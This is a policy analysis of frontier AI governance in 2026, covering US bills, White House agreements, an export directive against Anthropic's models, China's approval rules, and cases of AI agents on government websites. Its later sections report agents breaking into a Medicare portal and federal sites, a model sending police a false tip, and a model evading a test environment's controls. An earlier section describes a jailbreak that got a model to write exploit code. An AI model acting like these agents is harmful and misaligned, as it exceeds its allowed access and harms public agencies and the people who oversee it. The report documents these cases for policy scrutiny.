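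The draft considers safeguards good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. If $B$ stands for the expected benefit and the catastrophe has probability $p$ and cost $C$, a simple version of the test is

$$B > p \times C.$$

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a model has $20 billion in expected benefits. The model passes the test if the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent, because the expected loss is $10 billion, but fails at 3 percent, when the expected loss is $30 billion. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability well enough to distinguish the two cases. The test also permits a larger risk if the model is more lucrative, whether or not the people who bear the risk receive the benefits.

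The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related objection to OpenAI's separate blueprint for a federal law, arguing that its audits and risk evaluations depend on methods that do not yet exist. The objection also applies to the draft, since the Center may license an auditor only if it finds every element of the auditor's plan adequate. Auditors' incentives are another problem, because the developer selects and pays its auditor, and an injured person could sue a licensed auditor only for wilful misconduct. The Center can revoke the licence of an auditor that passes unsafe models, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the threat of a lawsuit.

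### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

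On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It drops the vague clause about failed safeguards and adds California's clause about deceptive models. It keeps the rule that theft of weights or loss of control counts even without an injury.

The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the procedure. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge the order in the federal courts in Washington.

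The state laws lack this power, which would apply even to a model that its developer never released. Its limits are uncertain. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which could mean that the risk exists now, even if the harm might be years away. On that reading, the Secretary could suspend almost any very capable model, though a court would probably require something more urgent. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds, so other officials could not easily act if the Secretary chose not to.

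| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Discussion draft | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Line for a "large" developer | $500 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue | Over three years, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending |
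| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Twice a year | Yearly check of compliance; for the largest developers, also an assessment at least every six months |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, for staff who manage serious risks | No | Yes, for all staff and contractors | None in the summary |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day | The same; $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order |
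| Power to suspend a model | No | No | No | Yes |

Counting spending as well as revenue covers laboratories that invest heavily before they sell much, but not those that sell nothing. Federal officials could raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If better training methods produced dangerous models below 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

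The bill has not become law. LegiScan's September record, *US HB9925* (2026), lists it as referred to two House committees. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), no AI bill that left committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

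### One national rule or several

Supporters of a single rule say that a patchwork of state laws would burden developers without making anyone safer. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors made this argument when they introduced it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Some evidence supports the argument. From January, a developer could have to report the same escaped model to two offices, with deadlines 12 days apart. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

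But the patchwork of state laws on frontier safety is still small. New York rewrote its act to match California's, and its new office can accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own, as Davis Polk notes. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to report the same information to two states.

A better argument for federal law is that the national government can do things the states cannot do well. It holds classified information about weapons, which an auditor may need to judge whether a model's help is dangerous. It can also suspend a model nationwide. A state that stopped a release within its borders would do little to protect its residents if the model were on sale in a neighboring state.

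The federal texts provide the best evidence for letting states experiment. Both use California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, as well as its list of crimes. Between June and July, the sponsors replaced California's 15-day deadline with New York's 72-hour one. They could choose between two existing rules because two states had passed laws while Congress had not. State experiments can show which reporting rules are practical, but not which law best prevents catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare and a model released under one state's rules affects people in all the others.

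The June draft would preempt any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", including models far below the federal compute threshold, on which the draft itself imposes no safety duties. States would keep their general laws and their rules on deployed models, so parts of SB 53 might survive. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower, covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, all of which the bill itself regulates. According to the summary, the bill stops states from imposing "new" obligations but is also aimed at the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois, so a court might have to decide whether those laws survive.

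Under both texts, state attorneys general could choose to receive federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. This would preserve some enforcement if the Justice Department lost interest.

The June draft's timing is harder to defend. Its ban on state laws and its federal duties would expire on the same day, after three years. But the ban would take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. During that first year, California could not enforce its rules on model development, and most of the federal replacements would not yet apply. Congress could close this gap by delaying the ban until the first licensed auditors had reported.

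## The White House's voluntary agreements of 2026

While these bills were pending in Congress, the White House dealt with developers directly. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting them to show the government their most capable models before release. Officials finished the detailed arrangements in August, and on 29 September six companies signed a separate accord on internal controls. None of these documents obliges a company to do anything. The Biden administration had obtained similar promises from seven companies in July 2023, including outside testing before release, and it could not enforce those either. In 2026, unlike in 2023, the government also forced a model off the market.

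### Early access for the government

In its provisions on frontier models, the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), addresses only the danger of hacking. It directed several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

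Developers cannot look up the threshold, but they can ask the government whether a model still in development crosses it. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Officials and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before its public release, so the public could wait much longer than the 30 days often given in press reports.

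The time allotted to the government was a compromise. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to publish anything. A company that stays out faces no penalty, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or "preclearance". It also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer whose 30-day test ran to 40 days could not sue under the order. Another clause leaves the agencies' existing legal powers as they were, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

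### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to stop any foreign national from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

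Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if nothing leaves the country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind. The industry had little reason to expect it, because the administration had declined to enforce its predecessor's controls on model weights.

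According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several of them found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It also reports that every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit, even its own small model, Haiku 4.5. According to the report, testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the department that had issued the directive, examined the old and new safeguards and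 agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

This account comes from a company with a strong reason to play down the flaw. But if the comparison with other models is right, the controls did little for security, because an attacker could have used Kimi instead, which no American directive could have withdrawn.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it removed the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

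The only specific terms in public come from Anthropic, which does not call them conditions. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless programming requests. It also made four commitments to the government:

- early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards;
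- quick notice of serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) and of patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- help in developing a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

The first of these goes further than the June order. It covers safeguards as well as the model, is not limited to hacking, and mentions no 30-day maximum. Although the controls were gone, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other organisations could have Mythos.

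### Compulsory powers behind a voluntary arrangement

OpenAI had a similar experience that month, though it received no export directive. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that officials approved access case by case. This looks a lot like the licensing that the June order explicitly does not authorise. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, calls the arrangement "soft compliance" and thinks a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

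According to a Politico report cited by Bove, Anthropic's Amodei at first resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would have to consider the risk of the government turning its models off again. That pressure makes a promise of early access only partly voluntary.

The Commerce Department got a model withdrawn within hours, which answers the common complaint that governments lack the power to act on AI. But export controls were poorly suited to the task, because they restrict access by nationality, and an American criminal can misuse a model as easily as a foreign one. The directive amounted to a recall only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality. A developer that verified nationality could have kept serving Americans, and one that used a dangerous model only internally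 could have kept using it with American staff.

There was also no rule that Anthropic could have followed to avoid the directive. It had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the government and others, but officials still acted three days after release. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe models if a statute makes the process transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". The suspension procedure in the FRONTIER Act would come closer to meeting these conditions.

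Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be to warrant action. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique on how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure, because Haiku 4.5 could do the same work. A shared scale would give officials a reason not to act in such cases. Unless officials develop their own scale, the government would also be using a test written by the companies to decide whether to restrain them.

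### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

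More than ten companies sent representatives to a closed meeting at the White House the next day. 高 reports that only they were to learn the details. Some attendees discussed whether they needed another meeting to settle the remaining points, so the description "final" may have been premature. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were jointly leading the policy.

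One detail that became public is that government advisers told the companies the tests would not, for now, cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued that such models improve security and competition, and that restricting them would leave the market to a few companies with closed models. That may be a good argument against a ban, but it is a poor reason to test open models less. Anthropic could withdraw Fable from its own servers in an evening, whereas a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore the last chance to find a problem while the developer can still withhold the model.

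The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The accord of 29 September

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

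The signatories agreed that a company training and deploying frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and use, and keep the models from hacking into systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company acts on them. The companies will also meet regularly to develop common standards.

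Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, which binds the government and can be enforced in court. Mascellino reports that the accord created no new regulatory requirements and that Trump expected the companies to police themselves. The accord does acknowledge that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

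| | June order and August framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| What companies promise | Nothing in the order; those that take part may give up to 30 days' early access | Internal controls, internal checks, an outside audit and board oversight |
| Who tests | The government, against a classified benchmark | The company, then an auditor or evaluator from outside |
| Who may see the results | Officials; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The board committee |
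| What happens on a breach | No penalty in the order; the framework is secret | No legal penalty |

The accord's name is confusing. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage and asked Congress to write the new term into law. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so campaigners can propose banning it while keeping ordinary AI. Under the order, the term also covers ordinary AI such as spam filters. American officials negotiating with other countries over superintelligence will have to explain which meaning they intend.

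### Speed, secrecy and company boards

Defenders of the voluntary approach can point to its speed, since the administration designed a testing framework in 60 days while the FRONTIER Act sat in committee. They can also point to the NSA's classified knowledge of real attacks and defences, which a private auditor would probably lack. Publishing the benchmark might help attackers and would let developers train a model to score just under the threshold.

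A licensing system, the alternative to voluntary agreements, would take years to build and could delay harmless models along with dangerous ones. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the country's lead in AI. The order rejects "overly burdensome regulation".

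These advantages are real, but they don't justify keeping the whole framework secret. A university can publish its syllabus without revealing the exam questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, made a similar point in a letter to Trump on 9 September. The 27 other organisations that signed it ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. The signatories accepted that parts of the framework might need to stay confidential, but argued that the government must disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operation.

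The signatories also warned that if only the largest companies see the rules, the framework could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models at the expense of smaller and open-source laboratories. The August meeting gave them good reason to worry, because a start-up that wasn't invited cannot prepare for a test it knows nothing about. The order does, however, let any developer ask about its own model. The signatories were also concerned that Congress was trying to write a law on frontier models without having seen how the government already reviewed them.

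Five Democratic senators had raised similar objections before the August meeting. They asked the White House how it evaluated models and on what basis it had placed controls on Anthropic, and they called for clear rules instead of shifting instructions. Their call for clear rules is also the best reply to the argument from speed. The June directive was extremely fast, but it may have taken a model away from hundreds of millions of people over a flaw that many other models shared.

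The September accord has the opposite weakness, because it gives the government almost no role. It calls for an outside auditor, and its structure resembles the one that American public companies use for their accounts, where an independent committee of the board oversees the auditor. Critics of self-regulation would therefore be slightly unfair to say that it leaves company boards to audit themselves. But unlike the system for financial audits, the accord has no common standard yet, no regulator to supervise the auditors and, as far as press accounts show, no duty to publish the audit.

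Its board committees may also be weaker than they sound. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could vote out directors who blocked a model he wanted to release. The company also designs the controls, so an auditor's finding that they work as designed does not establish that the model is safe enough to release.

The companies could make these promises enforceable without waiting for Congress. California already requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a signatory that added the four layers to its framework would be legally as well as morally obliged to follow them.

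## China's registration rules and planned AI law

A company in China needs the government's approval before it can release a chatbot to the public. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. They cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. US officials, by contrast, had to improvise with export controls to get Anthropic's Fable withdrawn three days after its release.

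### How a service gets approved

The Interim Measures require a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from older rules on social media, and in practice it covers almost every public chatbot.

The company first assesses itself or hires someone to do it. SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from China's market regulator and standards agency, has governed this step since November 2025. An earlier technical document, TC260-003 of February 2024, shows how the tests work. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to subvert the state or damage to the national image. The others are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and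 answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

Under the 2024 document, the company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so the company cannot pass by making the model refuse all political questions.

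The company then files the results with the CAC's provincial office, which checks the documents, usually tests the model, and passes the case to the national office. A successful applicant gets a filing number that it must display to users. By the end of 2024, 302 services had one.

This filing amounts to a request for permission before release. The Chinese term, 备案 (*bei'an*), means putting something on record, and in other areas of Chinese law it often refers to a notice that officials only receive. Here, officials can refuse the filing or leave it unanswered. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until 31 August, when the first approvals were granted.

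Two other steps are closer to notification. A provider must file a description of its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service. A company whose product only uses a model that another company has already filed goes through a lighter procedure, 登记 (*dengji*), at the provincial office. English accounts often call all of these steps "registration", which obscures that only one of them can delay a new model.

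After release, the provider is responsible for the model's output much as a publisher would be. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label generated content with both a notice that people can see or hear and a hidden marker in the file's data that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must look for the marker and warn their users. A user may ask for a copy without the visible notice but must then label it, and the provider must keep a record for six months.

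### Models and uses outside the rules

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and laboratories that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They contain no compute threshold, so even the country's most capable model needs no approval if its developer keeps it in-house, while a small company needs approval to offer the public a chatbot that suggests recipes. The rules also do not cover services sold only to users abroad. It is less clear whether they cover publishing a model's weights, because they regulate services and a person who downloads the weights may never use a service.

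The exemption for internal work covers some of the most ambitious projects in Chinese AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". A company could work toward either goal for months before it had anything to file.

In August 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The filing tests were not designed to find this problem, and none of the 31 risks in the 2024 document concerns a model that evades its testers.

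Regulators have begun to address this sort of behaviour separately. In joint guidelines on AI agents issued in May 2026, the CAC and other bodies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent actions. They also said that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own initiative.

### What "safety" and "loss of control" mean in Chinese texts

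The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security, and translators have called the 2025 standard both "safety requirements" and "security requirements". An English reader of a document on "AI safety" may expect tests for deception or for help with weapons and instead find limits on political speech. "Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) is also ambiguous. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI development as an official aim. In Chinese technology policy, though, "controllable" often means that the country does not depend on foreign suppliers, not that people can switch a system off.

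The most important text for this vocabulary is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the first version in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance and version 2.0 a year later. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes the change as a move from a static list of risks to managing AI over its full life cycle. Version 2.0 makes technical recommendations for each stage, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European standards bodies.

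The first framework said it could not be ruled out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 adds that this could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and introduces the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website links this principle to threats to human survival.

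Loss of control, in the usual English sense, means that people can no longer direct or stop a system, whether or not the AI is self-aware or wants power. A badly designed trading system that nobody could shut down would qualify. The frameworks' scenario is narrower, more dramatic and set in the future. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires developers to assess their current models for tendencies such as deception and self-replication.

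The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), covers more than this scenario and is ordinarily used even for a car skidding. The May guidelines list "operational loss of control" by agents alongside data poisoning and software flaws, apparently meaning a malfunction. Framework 2.0 also applies 失控 to the danger of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons reaching the wrong people, which English speakers would call misuse or proliferation. Counting mentions of "loss of control" in Chinese documents would therefore exaggerate official concern about rogue AI unless someone read each passage.

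China's concern about AI risks is still genuine. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats Framework 2.0 as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI's dangers. It finds growing worry about loss of control and about abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

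### The planned law and the *Qiushi* essay

China has no comprehensive national AI law. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, but the 2025 plan dropped it. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), said that China would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

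This is a stronger statement than the justice minister's in March, which promised faster research on legislation. But it came from a deputy head of department at an agency that cannot pass laws, and Wang gave no date. The commitment to cover a system's whole life cycle could be important because it would include training, whereas the present rules apply only from public release. Framework 2.0 already covers the whole cycle but is not binding, so the commitment's effect depends largely on whether the new standards will be compulsory.

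Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might pursue aims that people never intended and endanger humanity's survival. jacquesthibs reports that, according to Matt Sheehan, one of the two researchers who analysed Framework 2.0, no outlet of comparable authority had used stronger words about existential risk.

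The essay's term is 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), which jacquesthibs says some Chinese readers take as a looser "intelligence burst". Chinese writers discussing the technical idea, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate, more often use 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*), which uses the word for a bomb exploding. The essay is a serious warning on either translation, though, because its talk of human survival is hard to read loosely.

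Some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. But in an earlier dialogue in the Party's newspaper, the AI researcher Zeng Yi thought it better to slow down a little and build a solid basis for safety. Zeng argued that training on human feedback would very probably fail to align a superintelligence (People's Daily, 2026).

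These texts differ widely in authority.

| Text | Source | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) and labelling rules (2025) | CAC and other agencies | Binding; under the Interim Measures, regulators can order a provider to suspend its service |
| Basic safety requirements (2025) | SAMR and SAC | Formally a recommended standard, but regulators use it to judge filings |
| Guidelines on agents (2026) | CAC and other agencies | Official guidance, ranking below formal rules |
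| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | TC260, under the CAC | Advisory; a guide to future standards |
| Announcement of 3 November 2026 | Planning agency | A statement of intent |
| *Qiushi* essay (2026) | Party journal | No legal force; a signal of what the Party is willing to discuss |

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also proposed an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, but the plan did not win formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. The signatories were China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve other Asian countries. Neither the United States nor any European Union member signed. Eight more countries,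 including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members.

The agreement describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance, and keep AI's development "beneficial, safe and fair" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Xi presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). This emphasis on development will appeal to governments that have had no seat in other AI forums. The official descriptions mention no power to inspect developers, set binding limits or settle disputes.

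The organisation is not yet operating. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, through a vote of its legislature on 6 November. 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部*, quote a foreign ministry spokesman who said China was still working to get the organisation running and that it would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026).

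### Strong control, built for another purpose

China has stronger control than any other major state over the release of AI services offered to the public at home. The EU requires developers to document and assess their models but does not approve each one before release, and the American arrangements are formally voluntary. Chinese officials can hold back a chatbot without showing that it is dangerous. They also publish the standard they apply, so a Chinese developer knows far more about the test it faces than an American developer knows about the NSA's classified benchmark.

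A less favorable reading is that the system exists to protect the political order and does little about dangerous capabilities. The rules apply to services that can influence public opinion, which excludes models the public never uses. The tests also support this reading, because they examine how the finished product answers questions, whereas OpenAI and other developers look for dangerous capabilities in versions that rarely refuse. A Chinese model that was capable of explaining how to break into a power grid, but refused to, could pass. If its developer then published the weights, anyone with modest skill could retrain it to stop refusing.

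The pass marks were also chosen with ordinary users in mind. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of forbidden requests, and that each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success. Someone who tries 20 times succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

A censor may tolerate that because one forbidden answer shown to one person changes little, but a single successful request for instructions on making a pathogen may be enough to cause serious harm.

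The second reading therefore describes the present rules better, but China could change them more easily than that reading suggests. The CAC has the staff, the procedure and the power to refuse services, and it could add tests for weapons or hacking risks to the filing without waiting for the legislature. But no outside body would check its decisions. The CAC is also an office of the Communist Party, and it publishes the services it accepts but not its reasons for rejecting others. Developers and the public would struggle to tell whether it had blocked a model for being dangerous or for being politically inconvenient.

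Extending control to models that a company uses only internally would be a bigger change, because the Interim Measures expressly exempt them. If officials take the warning in *Qiushi* seriously, the planned law would need to replace that exemption more than any other part of the current system.

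## AI agents on government websites: a test of existing law

China's rules exempt models that a company uses only internally, and the EU's rules exempt testing before release. In 2026, models caused problems for governments during internal use and testing. While OpenAI was training and testing its agents (models that can act on their own, for example by browsing the web), some of them got into government websites in Australia and the United States. During one of Anthropic's tests, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. These incidents did little damage, but they are a good test of whether countries can rely on existing laws, because hacking and misleading the police were illegal long before AI.

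### What the agents did

The Australian breach began when OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, Medicare.

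The agent obtained both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, or kept its access. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) puts the number of government systems involved in Australia that month at four.

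After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed billions of past runs and discovered the breach. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia provides for the public to report security flaws. Staff saw the message the next afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then revealed the breach to reporters and called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

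On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also targeted American agencies. The agents accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They also tried to hack an Education Department website (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) dates the access to "this summer" and reports the agencies' statement that no private data was exposed.

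In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a police website about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying it might have information about one of them. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October and published its account two days later.

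That account, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes several other cases, some on federal, state and local government sites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic says these actions had minimal impact and were much less serious than the security incidents it reported in July and September. It nevertheless suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

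### How long the authorities waited

| | Medicare portal | SEC and Commerce Department sites | Philadelphia police site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | Summer | 18 July |
| Detection by the company | By 12 August | Unclear | Unclear |
| Notice to the authority | 10 September | Unclear | 7 October |
| Publication | 24 September | 25 September | 9 October |
| From event to notice | 83 days | Unclear | 81 days |
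| From event to publication | 97 days | About 25 to 116 days | 83 days |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. News reports often give the delay before notice as 84 days because they count from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The range for the American sites assumes that "summer" means June to August.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. A 72-hour deadline like the one New York will impose from January would have required OpenAI to send its notice by 15 August, 26 days before it did. That would have cut the total delay by less than a third. Only better monitoring could have shortened the rest.

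Those 26 days still matter because, throughout them, OpenAI knew of a flaw in a government server that someone else could have found and exploited. The company has said it wanted to finish investigating before giving Australia a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A full account is useful, but Services Australia needed only a sentence or two to start fixing the server.

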